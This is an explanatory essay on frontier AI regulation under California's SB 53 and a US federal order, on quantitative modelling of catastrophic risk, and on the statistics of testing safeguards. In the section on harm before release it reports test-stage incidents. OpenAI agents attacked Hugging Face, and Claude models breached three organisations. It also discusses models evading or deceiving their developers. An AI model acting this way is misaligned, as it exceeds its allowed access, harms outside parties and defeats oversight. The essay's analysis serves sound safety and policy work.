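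Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should cover large developers instead of particular models or their uses. One advantage is that a review of the whole company can include models it never sells, but this approach misses a small firm with one dangerous model.

Officials can instead test what a model can do, as they do under the federal order. This catches small, efficient models that a compute limit misses. However, a developer can't be sure that its model is covered until the model has been built and tested, and the tests detect only the abilities that testers thought to measure. De Mooy wants the government to publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review, so that developers can predict before training ends whether their models will be reviewed. She also warns that important abilities increasingly come from several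 models working together, which a review of one model at a time would miss.

California's triggers may change. By January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. The law's full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the department to consider whether developers can know in advance that the law covers them, how simple the rule is and whether outsiders can verify it. Those criteria favour triggers based on compute and revenue over ones based on capability. The updates are also meant to keep up with the frontier, so if the compute limit rose, a model could fall out of scope because its rivals had become more powerful, even though it was no safer than before.

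### Two lists of harms

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in at least one of three ways:

- It gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
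- Without meaningful human supervision, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes harm from information that people could already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes the lawful activities of the federal government.

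An earlier draft required more than 100 casualties, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. If casualties follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.2, events with more than 50 casualties are 2.3 times as common as events with more than 100, but account for only 15 percent more expected harm. The list of causes probably matters more than the minimum, because an event with an unlisted cause is out of scope however many people it kills. The definition also makes no distinction above the minimum. An event that kills 60 people and one that kills 60 million are both catastrophic, and the law lets the developer decide how much more attention the larger one deserves.

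The federal order covers fewer harms. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up the scheme in section 3.

The agencies first develop a classified set of tests for "advanced cyber capabilities" and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA then decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. A developer may ask for that decision while still working on the model.

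If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure. The section states that nothing in it authorises a compulsory licence or any other form of permission for new models.

None of these steps requires an official to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, or even whether the developer's safeguards are adequate. The government learns how well the model can hack, and defenders may get an early chance to use the model. The order does not mention biological weapons or loss of control.

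The following invented events show how much depends on the definitions.

| Event | Within SB 53's definition? | Within the order's cyber tests? |
|---|---|---|
| A model gives expert help with a pathogen that kills 10,000 people | Yes | No |
| A criminal directs a model through each step of a cyberattack that kills 200 | Apparently not | Yes |
| An unsupervised model attacks a hospital network and 60 patients die | Yes | Yes |
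| A model escapes its developer's control and does $2 billion of damage | Yes | Only if it does so by hacking |
| Bad medical advice kills 500 people in separate cases | No | No |

SB 53 does not cover the criminal's attack because it includes cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human supervision. It does not cover the medical deaths because they do not come from a single incident, and bad advice is also not on its list of causes. Ordinary product-safety law might deal with those deaths, but it is less clear who would deal with the criminal's attack without the federal scheme.

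### The unpublished framework

In August, an official confirmed that the framework was finished but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House also withheld the measures it would use in testing and the date when companies would start. In September, CBS News added that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part. However, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company had submitted its Astra model.

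The secrecy has led to a lawsuit against federal agencies, which Hale (2026) reported in early September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the choice of models among the things the public did not know.

The reports that specify what the framework covers describe it as hacking. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, calls it a way to test the hacking abilities of advanced American models. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* describes it as an evaluation of cybersecurity risks, and cites a Politico report that officials would examine only American developers' top products and exempt cheaper software. If so, a cheap or foreign model could have the same abilities and never be reviewed.

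The government also addressed other harms, but outside the framework. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a one-page voluntary accord at the White House. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that the signatories promised controls on cyber, biological and chemical threats during training and deployment, and controls to stop models from gaining unintended access to computer systems. The companies run these controls themselves and have them audited.

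The president then set up a Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force on AI. It commissioned a study of cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", according to *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) in RedState, a conservative news site. The Force has 120 days to report to the president and may consider whether developers should have a legal duty to tell the government about breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. This work could lead to a broader review, but as of early November 2026, nobody had published evidence that the framework itself covered biological harms or loss of control.

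The government may still test for biological harms elsewhere. CAISSI, the government's testing centre, has worked with companies on both biosecurity and cyber evaluations, according to The Space Lab's *Trump's White House Is Testing OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google* (2026). There is reason to test for biological harms, since CBS News reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said it had stopped several possible attempts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons.

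But the centre no longer publishes its assessments, and the White House recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). According to a fuller copy of the story, Head Topics' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, critics fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry, while other people hope the move will bring the centre more influence and money.

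The government can also stop a release, despite the order's clause about licensing. On 12 June, ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. De Mooy says the shutdown lasted nineteen days. Two weeks after the controls began, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group at the government's request and waited for approval before the general launch.

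The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without clear authority from Congress. The think tank, a critic of the administration, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. A government that can intervene for any reason could in principle stop a model because of a biological danger that its cyber tests don't cover, but it would first have to learn about the danger from somebody else.

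### Harm before release

The 30 days of government access under the federal order come just before a developer shares its model with partners. SB 53 likewise requires a large developer to publish its summary of catastrophic risks by the time it deploys a model, which the law defines as giving the model to a third party for purposes other than development or evaluation. Several models under test in 2026 did real damage with no customer involved.

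OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July 2026, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability in an environment that was meant to be closed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) counted about 1,200 agents in the test and found that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI later paused part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). Testing a single agent might not have revealed the danger, which fits De Mooy's point about models that work together.

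Anthropic then searched the records of more than 141,000 of its own cyber tests. The Space Lab reports that Anthropic found three cases, in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) dates the faulty tests back to April. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally. Harmful software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 outside systems.

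Three cases in 141,000 tests is about 1 in 47,000. If the chance were the same in every test, a team that ran 1,000 tests would have a 98 percent chance of seeing no break-ins. The rate depends as much on Anthropic's test environments as on its models, because mistakes in setting up the environments let the models reach the internet. Another laboratory's rate could be much higher or lower.

These break-ins show that an unreleased model can affect the outside world, though they don't show how likely a catastrophe during testing is. A review just before release comes too late to prevent this kind of harm, and the tests for that review can themselves cause it. Testers often turn off a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, so the model may be most dangerous when only its developer has access to it.

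Models should still be reviewed separately before release, because release gives access to many more people who might misuse them. The chance that a model escapes control depends much less on how many customers use it. OpenAI requires a safety review both before employees start using a model and before release, which suits these two risks better than a single check at the end.

SB 53 covers part of the earlier period by requiring large developers to explain in their published plans how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also review their assessments and the "adequacy of mitigations" before extensive internal use as well as before deployment, but the law sets no limit on the risk that may remain. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's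 Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

The attack on Hugging Face lasted three days, so a quarterly summary could easily arrive after a similar attack was over. The law does not define "internal use", so a developer could argue that a test isn't a use. The summaries are confidential, and the public can't obtain them through a records request, according to AGORA's copy of the law. Outsiders therefore can't check whether an assessment covered the right dangers.

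Developers must separately report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most definitions of such an incident require death, bodily injury or harm on the scale of the law's catastrophic risks. A break-in that damages only computers would count mainly if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore have no clear duty to report a serious warning of a future catastrophe.

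In October 2026 NIST, the NSA and the federal government's cybersecurity agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation, which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises. The agencies recommend a risk assessment before each training run or evaluation, and they define near misses as well as incidents. Their definition of an incident covers only actions that nobody instructed the model to take. If an outsider tricks a model into an attack, the agencies treat the attack as instructed, so a developer that counted only these incidents would miss such attacks.

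### The case for covering less

A government that reviews AI systems only for hacking risks can use experts it already employs. The NSA has experts in breaking into computers, but it would need others to judge whether advice about a biological virus was useful. De Mooy criticises the framework's secrecy but considers a security review before release reasonable in principle, and notes that governments have reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses for decades. Semafor argues that nobody can certify that a model is safe, but that early access gives the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which it may have good reason to keep secret.

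Cyber tests also give clear results. A tester can let the model attack a copy of a network and see whether it gets in. Testers can't release a pathogen to see how far it spreads, so biological tests measure intermediate steps, such as the quality of a model's answers or a novice's progress in a laboratory. A laboratory study can take months, which doesn't fit into 30 days. A slow review also delays benefits, including using the same model to repair insecure software.

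Whether a specialised review finds more danger than a broad one depends on how good the reviewers would be at testing other areas. Suppose a team has time for 300 tests, and a model has one serious flaw in each of three areas. Each test has a 1 percent chance of revealing the flaw in its area. With all 300 tests in one area, the team has a 95 percent chance of finding that flaw and no chance of finding the others. With 100 tests in each area, it has a 63 percent chance of finding each flaw, so it finds 1.9 flaws on average instead of 0.95. The narrow review is better only if each flaw in the other two areas matters less than a quarter as much as the flaw in the specialist area.

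But if the team knew so little about the other two areas that it had only a 10 percent chance of finding each flaw there, the broad review would find 0.83 flaws on average. The narrow review would again do better, unless the flaws outside its scope were much more serious, as they may well be for rare catastrophes. A biological flaw that could lead to millions of deaths would justify hiring biologists, even if their tests were less conclusive than the cyber tests.

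A narrow review does the least harm when another reviewer covers what it leaves out, so the second reviewer needs to know what that is. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the director of the NSA has authority both to set the standard for covered models and to decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. The government could publish the list of harms under review without revealing its tests. De Mooy notes that the US government has for decades published which encryption and computing hardware its export controls cover while keeping its assessment methods secret.

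## Estimating the chance of a catastrophe

A reviewer who has decided which harms to cover still needs some idea of how likely each one is. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI developers typically don't measure this. They test what a model can do and, if it passes a capability threshold, add the safeguards tied to that threshold.

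### From an ability to a probability

Developers like capability thresholds because they can test whether a model crosses them before release. They can give each new model the same hacking exercises and compare the scores, but nobody can observe how often an unreleased model causes a disaster.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares company thresholds for cyberattacks. At OpenAI, a model reaches the "High" level if, among other things, it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. At Magic, another developer, one criterion for the critical level is that a model makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find unknown software flaws. Meta starts from bad outcomes, such as an automated break-in at a company with good security, and works back to the abilities an attacker would need. None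 of the three definitions includes a figure for how often the harm would happen. Jackson and colleagues object that company thresholds are typically not based on specific threat models, meaning accounts of who would attack whom and how.

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found no explicit link between that definition and the company's capability thresholds. Companies also set different thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) warns that this could lead to a race to the bottom, and proposes common thresholds based on risk.

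*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats a dangerous ability as a hazard in the safety-engineering sense. Several more things must happen before a hazard causes harm. With a biological weapon, for example, someone must want to make one, get useful answers despite the safeguards, acquire the materials, succeed in the laboratory and release the weapon before anyone intervenes. The paper maps such paths for six kinds of catastrophe. The maps show where a safeguard could block a path, but they don't include probabilities.

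Suppose 100 people a year seriously try to make a weapon, and a model raises each one's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. The yearly chance of an attack rises from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100. If only 10 people try, it rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The model would score the same on a biology test in both cases, because the test doesn't measure how many people try.

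A capability threshold is therefore a fair substitute for a probability only while the other factors that lead to a catastrophe stay roughly constant. Also, a model just below the threshold triggers no extra safeguards, although it may be almost as dangerous as one just above it. If the developer then stops considering the risk, it is in effect treating a small probability as zero.

### Splitting a disaster into stages

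To estimate the probability of a catastrophe, analysts build a *risk model*, a set of linked estimates running from what the AI can do to how much harm results. The approach comes from nuclear engineering. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first to use diagrams called fault trees and event trees on a large scale. A fault tree starts with an accident and traces the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree follows an initial failure through each safety system that might stop it. Engineers assign a probability to each branch and combine the probabilities.

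Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that this works only if engineers can list the ways a system might fail. That assumption is reasonable for a reactor but poor for a general-purpose AI system, which people can use for almost anything. After a workshop with 22 experts, they concluded that there is no agreement on the best current method for AI, although the European Union's code of practice tells developers to use "state of the art" methods.

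Murray and colleagues choose a few representative scenarios instead of trying to list them all. For each scenario, they estimate four quantities, both with and without help from AI: the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage if it does. The numbers below are invented but follow that structure.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
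| Attacks per group per year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 4% | 7.2% |
| Damage per successful attack | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $40 million | $156 million |

The 4 percent chance of success is the product of the attackers' chances at four stages, all of which they must complete: 20 percent for getting into the network, 50 percent for spreading through it, 80 percent for copying the data and 50 percent for locking the owner out. AI raises the first two chances to 30 and 60 percent and does not change the other two. The expected damage almost quadruples, although none of the four quantities in the table doubles.

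Multiplying the probabilities of the stages gives the right answer only if each figure is the chance of completing that stage *given* success at the earlier ones. Suppose an attack has five stages, and a tenth of all attackers can get through each one. If success at one stage had nothing to do with success at the others, 1 attack in 100,000 would succeed. But if a tenth of attackers were experts who always succeeded and the rest always failed, 1 in 10 attacks would succeed. An analyst who multiplied the five figures anyway would underestimate the risk 10,000-fold, and the error would grow with the number of stages.

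Murray and colleagues ask experts to estimate the chance of success at each stage, assuming the previous stage succeeded. This would solve the problem with the experts' estimates in the example, though it could still miss connections between stages further apart. The researchers track the connections with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each box is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity affects another. The AI's test scores are at the top. When an analyst enters a new score, the network updates the probabilities below it and the expected damage.

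### Nine risk models for cyberattacks

Murray's group, led from SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, built nine of these risk models, with scenarios ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by a major state. They based the figures without AI on records of attacks from before criminals had widely adopted it. For the AI's abilities, they used two public tests: Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws. The best scores they used, in October 2025, were 55 percent on Cybench and 12.5 percent on BountyBench.

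No formula converts a score on hacking puzzles into a number of successful attacks, so the group asked experts to estimate that number. It approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They all worked on a single scenario, in which a criminal group uses ransomware against small companies. Each expert had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, making 50 estimates in all. For each one, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. The experts then discussed their reasons in a workshop and gave a second round of estimates.

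This is a version of the Delphi technique, a standard way of collecting expert judgements. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) strongly recommends that AI companies use it to assess catastrophic risks. Experts can take part anonymously, which should make it easier for them to disagree with a famous colleague.

The experts' answers are combined using Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times to produce a range of possible results. Because each run uses only one expert's estimates, an expert who is pessimistic about every quantity produces some very high results. These would be much rarer if each run mixed different experts' answers.

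In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of the time increased the expected damage, and an AI that could do every task in the two tests would have increased it much further. That count isn't very informative, because Murray and colleagues had included only scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers. The more interesting result is that no single quantity explained the increase, since AI added attackers, attacks, successes and damage in proportions that varied between scenarios. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

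Even a careful risk model of this kind can miss rare catastrophes. The group favoured scenarios that had often happened in the past, which is sensible for ransomware but excludes anything unprecedented. They measured all harm in dollars, while acknowledging that attacks on infrastructure can kill people. They also fitted probability curves with a fixed maximum to the experts' answers, so no simulated attack can cause more damage than that maximum. This prevents absurd values but cuts off the heavy tail, which could contain much of the expected harm.

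The group also assumed that attackers have full use of the AI's dangerous abilities, whether by getting round the safeguards or by using a modified open model. This assumption pushes the estimate up and makes it an estimate of inherent risk, so a reviewer would still have to work out how much of that risk the safeguards remove.

### How far the experts disagree

The nine specialists gave fairly similar estimates of the chance of completing a stage, which can't be above 100 percent. They disagreed much more about quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, and the disagreement grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. So the estimates were least reliable for the most capable systems, which matter most for catastrophes.

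Murray and colleagues measured whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average, as might be expected if they allowed for the possibility that the others were right. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts made this allowance and others hardly did. One expert's figure with AI was three times lower than the figure without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the starting value. Another gave the same answer at every level of AI ability.

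Human experts are slow and expensive, so the group also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity experts and produce estimates across the scenarios. On the ransomware scenario, which human experts had also estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as high using the humans' answers. Nobody knows which result was closer to the truth, but a developer who used the simulated experts would have reported a much smaller risk.

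Ransomware is also a relatively easy case, because estimates can start from many past attacks. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes that loss of control over an AI would be unprecedented, so early estimates have to rely heavily on experts. It cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as an example of using expert judgement successfully. But nuclear engineers can check some of their judgements against records of how often pumps and valves fail.

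When experts disagree widely, the result can depend on how a reviewer combines their estimates. Suppose eight of nine experts put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 100,000 and the ninth puts it at 1 in 100. The median is 1 in 100,000, but the average is about 1 in 900. The ninth expert's estimate has no effect on the median but accounts for almost all of the average. If all nine experts deserve equal trust, the average is the right figure for calculating expected harm. Picking experts at random, as Murray and colleagues do, has the same effect as averaging. In the human estimates for their ransomware scenario, the average total was higher than three-quarters of the simulated totals, so a reviewer who quoted a typical value would have left out much of the expected damage.

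### Threats nobody has listed

All these methods start from a scenario that somebody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find more scenarios. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. The method is meant to keep moving events from the third group into the second and to estimate the risk of each one as it is added.

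The idea comes from American terrorism insurance. Under a federal programme, insurers receive a detailed account of an invented attack and have to calculate what they would owe. One account describes a car bomb that spreads radioactive material from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, and it specifies the wind direction. No such attack has happened, but an insurer can look up which of its customers have buildings and employees in the area.

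Carpenter and colleagues propose that an agency write similar accounts of AI catastrophes, including the points at which someone could have prevented them. Insurance underwriters, working separately from the writers, would estimate how often such an event might happen and how much it would cost. The separation matters because people who have spent weeks making a story convincing may overestimate how likely it is. The agency would add the results to a running total, publish them and write the next account.

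If an imagined event has a yearly chance of 1 in 500 and would cost $100 billion, it adds $200 million a year to the expected loss. An analyst who doesn't speculate might still include part of that amount because of casual reading. If they include a quarter of it, their estimate is $150 million a year too low. Carpenter and colleagues prove a general version of this result for any number of events.

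The proof assumes that the underwriters' errors average out to zero. Nobody can check this for events that have never happened, and a frightening story could easily push all the estimates up together. The terrorism programme offers little reassurance, because it mainly asks insurers what an attack would cost, not how likely it is.

Detail also makes the loss easier to estimate but the chance harder. An insurer needs to know the street corner where a bomb explodes to calculate the loss, but an attack on exactly that corner on exactly that day has almost no chance of happening. If the yearly chance of such a bomb somewhere in 50 large cities were 1 in 1,000, with every city and day equally likely, the chance for one city on one day would be about 1 in 18 million. The underwriters therefore have to estimate the chance of the whole class of events that the story represents, without counting the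 same class twice when two stories represent it.

However many accounts the agency writes, it will fail to imagine some catastrophes. Carpenter and colleagues admit that analysts who have worked through a long list may become overconfident and underestimate the remaining risk.

### When the analysis is wrong

An estimate can also be wrong because of a mistake in the analysis. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that for very unlikely disasters this possibility can matter more than the estimate itself. A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million really gives the chance *if the report's argument is sound*. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

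P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where P(X | A) is the chance of X given A. Suppose the report says 1 in a million, there is a 1 in 100 chance that its argument is flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is 1 in 1,000. The first term is just under 1 in a million, and the second is 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 10 in a million. The total is about 11 in a million, and nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. If the report had said 1 in 1,000 instead, the total would still be 1 in 1,000. The correction matters only when the reported probability is very low.

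The same formula applies when a developer concludes that a model gives no meaningful help with a weapon and so adds no risk. The first term is then zero, which leaves the second term, the chance that the tests missed something multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if they did. If those chances are 5 percent and 1 in 1,000, the risk is 50 in a million.

Ord and colleagues looked for evidence of how often careful work goes wrong. Journals retracted only about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but one statistical analysis estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in 1 to 2 percent of cases, although lives depend on it. These fields are far more settled than AI risk modelling, so 1 in 100 is probably too low an estimate of the chance that an AI risk model has a serious flaw. If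 the chance were 1 in 5, the total in the example would be about 200 in a million.

"Probing the Improbable" distinguishes three kinds of error: in the calculation, in the analyst's simplified description of the system, and in the underlying theory. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test is an example of the second kind. Its designers expected an explosion equivalent to between 4 and 8 million tons of TNT, but it reached 15 million, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers knew the relevant physics but had left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy.

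Their other main example is the safety case for a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States. Some people feared that the collider could create a form of matter that would consume the Earth, and physicists put the chance below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Their argument had around 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times the reported risk. Five years after the collider started running, two researchers found a flaw. The physicists had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, without allowing for the fact that nobody would be around to notice if the Earth had been destroyed.

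The corrected estimate was lower than the original, at less than 1 in a trillion. A flawed argument for safety doesn't mean that the thing is dangerous, so the total depends heavily on P(X | not A), which Ord and colleagues concede is the hardest term to estimate. In the first example, changing it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 raises the total to about 100 in a million, and changing it to 1 in 100,000 lowers the total to about 1 in a million. The formula is therefore more useful for rejecting an overconfident figure than for producing a new one. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) uses the same reasoning against a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10^40 that a later collider would destroy the Earth with a black hole, since no argument is anywhere near that reliable.

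The best remedy is a second analysis that doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. If two analyses both report 1 in a million and each has an independent 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000, and the total estimated risk falls from 11 in a million to about 1.1. But if half of all flaws affect both analyses, it falls only to about 6. Two AI reviews that use the same tests or consult the same experts would probably share many flaws. Ord and colleagues also suggest setting a team that tries to demonstrate the danger against one that tries to assess it neutrally, and checking whether a method correctly predicts smaller and more common accidents. Reviewers could check a risk model for cyberattacks this way every year, but passing the check would be weak evidence that the same method works for pandemics.

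### The charge of false precision

Some critics would rather have no figures at all. Ziosi and colleagues describe the worry that a number can hide how uncertain its authors were and create a false sense of precision. A reader may mistake "3.7 percent" for a measurement when it is an average of nine guesses.

Analysts can also steer a risk model towards the answer they want, sometimes without noticing. If a model multiplies ten uncertain quantities, lowering each one by 30 percent, which is often well within the plausible range, cuts the result by 97 percent, while raising each by 30 percent makes it nearly 14 times the original figure. Ord and colleagues expect this bias both in people who want to show that a technology is safe and in people who want to show that it is dangerous.

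Developers can also steer an estimate that uses words instead of numbers. The European code of practice lets them describe a risk as "moderate", or as "unlikely" with a "high" impact, instead of giving percentages. "Unlikely" may mean 1 in 10 to one person and 1 in a million to another, so a developer can choose a reassuring word that nobody can prove wrong. Murray and colleagues argue that published numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree. For example, a critic can argue that the figure for attacks per group is too low, which is much harder to do with the word "moderate".

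Another reply is that people who refuse to estimate a probability still act as if they had one. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which engineers warned against launching even though they had no large statistical trials to draw on either. The paper argues that when doing nothing is also an option, people have to work with rough and disputed probabilities because they have nothing better.

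Suppose releasing a model would save 100 lives a year but might cause a catastrophe that kills a million people. Judged by expected harm, the release makes sense only if the yearly chance of the catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000. A company that releases the model without estimating that chance has acted as though it were below that figure, even if nobody there believes it is or has evidence for it. Someone who follows a strict precautionary rule could decide without using a probability.

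The reply justifies only rough figures, but these are often enough. If the experts' answers in this example ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, the release would fail the standard whichever expert was right. If they ranged from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, the decision would depend on who was right, and the reviewers would need to find out which quantity in the risk model accounted for most of the disagreement.

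## What tests of safeguards can and cannot show

A reviewer who has estimated the inherent risk still needs to know how often the safeguards fail. For a model that people use over the internet, the main safeguards against misuse are training the model to refuse harmful requests, checking requests and answers with filters, and monitoring accounts. Testers typically send the system a set of harmful requests and count the harmful answers. This gives a failure rate, such as 1 in 1,000, for those requests and that version of the system.

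A failure rate, like a score on a capability test, doesn't by itself give the risk of catastrophe, which also depends on how many people will try and what follows a failure. Suppose 1,000 people a year seriously try to get help with a weapon, the safeguards fail in 1 attempt in 1,000, and each failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in catastrophe. The safeguards then fail about once a year, and the yearly chance of catastrophe is about 1 in 1,000.

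### What a clean record is worth

Testers of a good safeguard may see no failures. Statisticians can still bound the failure rate using the rule of three. If *n* independent tests produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of passing all *n* tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *np* ≈ 3, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A safeguard that fails more often than 3/*n* would therefore have less than a 5 percent chance of passing every test.

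| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Upper limit on failures in a million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

Tests of safeguards can bound the residual risk if the reviewer also has figures for the number of attempts and the chance that a failure leads to catastrophe. In the weapon example, with 1,000 attempts a year, 10,000 clean tests would limit failures to 0.3 a year and the yearly chance of catastrophe to about 3 in 10,000. The true number of failures could be far below that limit, or even zero. Lowering the bound on the yearly chance of catastrophe to 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean tests.

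The rule assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose testers run 10,000 tests by writing 100 versions of each of 100 requests. If all the versions of a request succeed or fail together, the testers learn only as much as they would from 100 tests, and the limit is 3 percent. The rule also assumes that testers recognise every failure. If the program that grades the answers misses half of the harmful ones, the limit doubles. If the developer repairs a weakness halfway through, the earlier tests were of a different system, so strictly speaking the count starts again.

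The hardest assumption to meet is that the tests resemble real attacks. Attackers can learn from each refusal and tell one another what worked. A weakness that shows up in 1 in 10,000 test requests could cause thousands of failures in a week once somebody publishes it.

### The limits of testing for very high reliability

Software engineers faced the same problem decades ago, when aircraft makers began to rely on computers for flight control. The usual target was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that testing cannot show that software meets a target like this. By the rule of three, the test would have to run for 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take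 about 340 years.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), using Bayesian statistics, in which evidence updates a starting belief. If an engineer starts with no view about the failure rate and then watches a program run for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it will survive another *s* hours is *t*/(*t* + *s*). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the program has only an even chance of surviving 1,000 more. To be far more confident than that, the engineer would need to start with a strong belief that the program is reliable, and that belief has to come from something other than the tests.

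AI developers have one advantage, which is that a chatbot test takes seconds and a large company can run many at once, so 300,000 tests may be feasible. But running more tests of the same kind doesn't make them more like a determined attacker's attempts.

### Predicting failures that testers haven't seen

Some researchers try to get more information out of each test. A language model can give different answers to the same request, so *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) considers each request's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. A request with a chance of 1 in 100 is much more worrying than one with a chance of 1 in a billion, although a tester who tries each request once will probably not see the behaviour either time.

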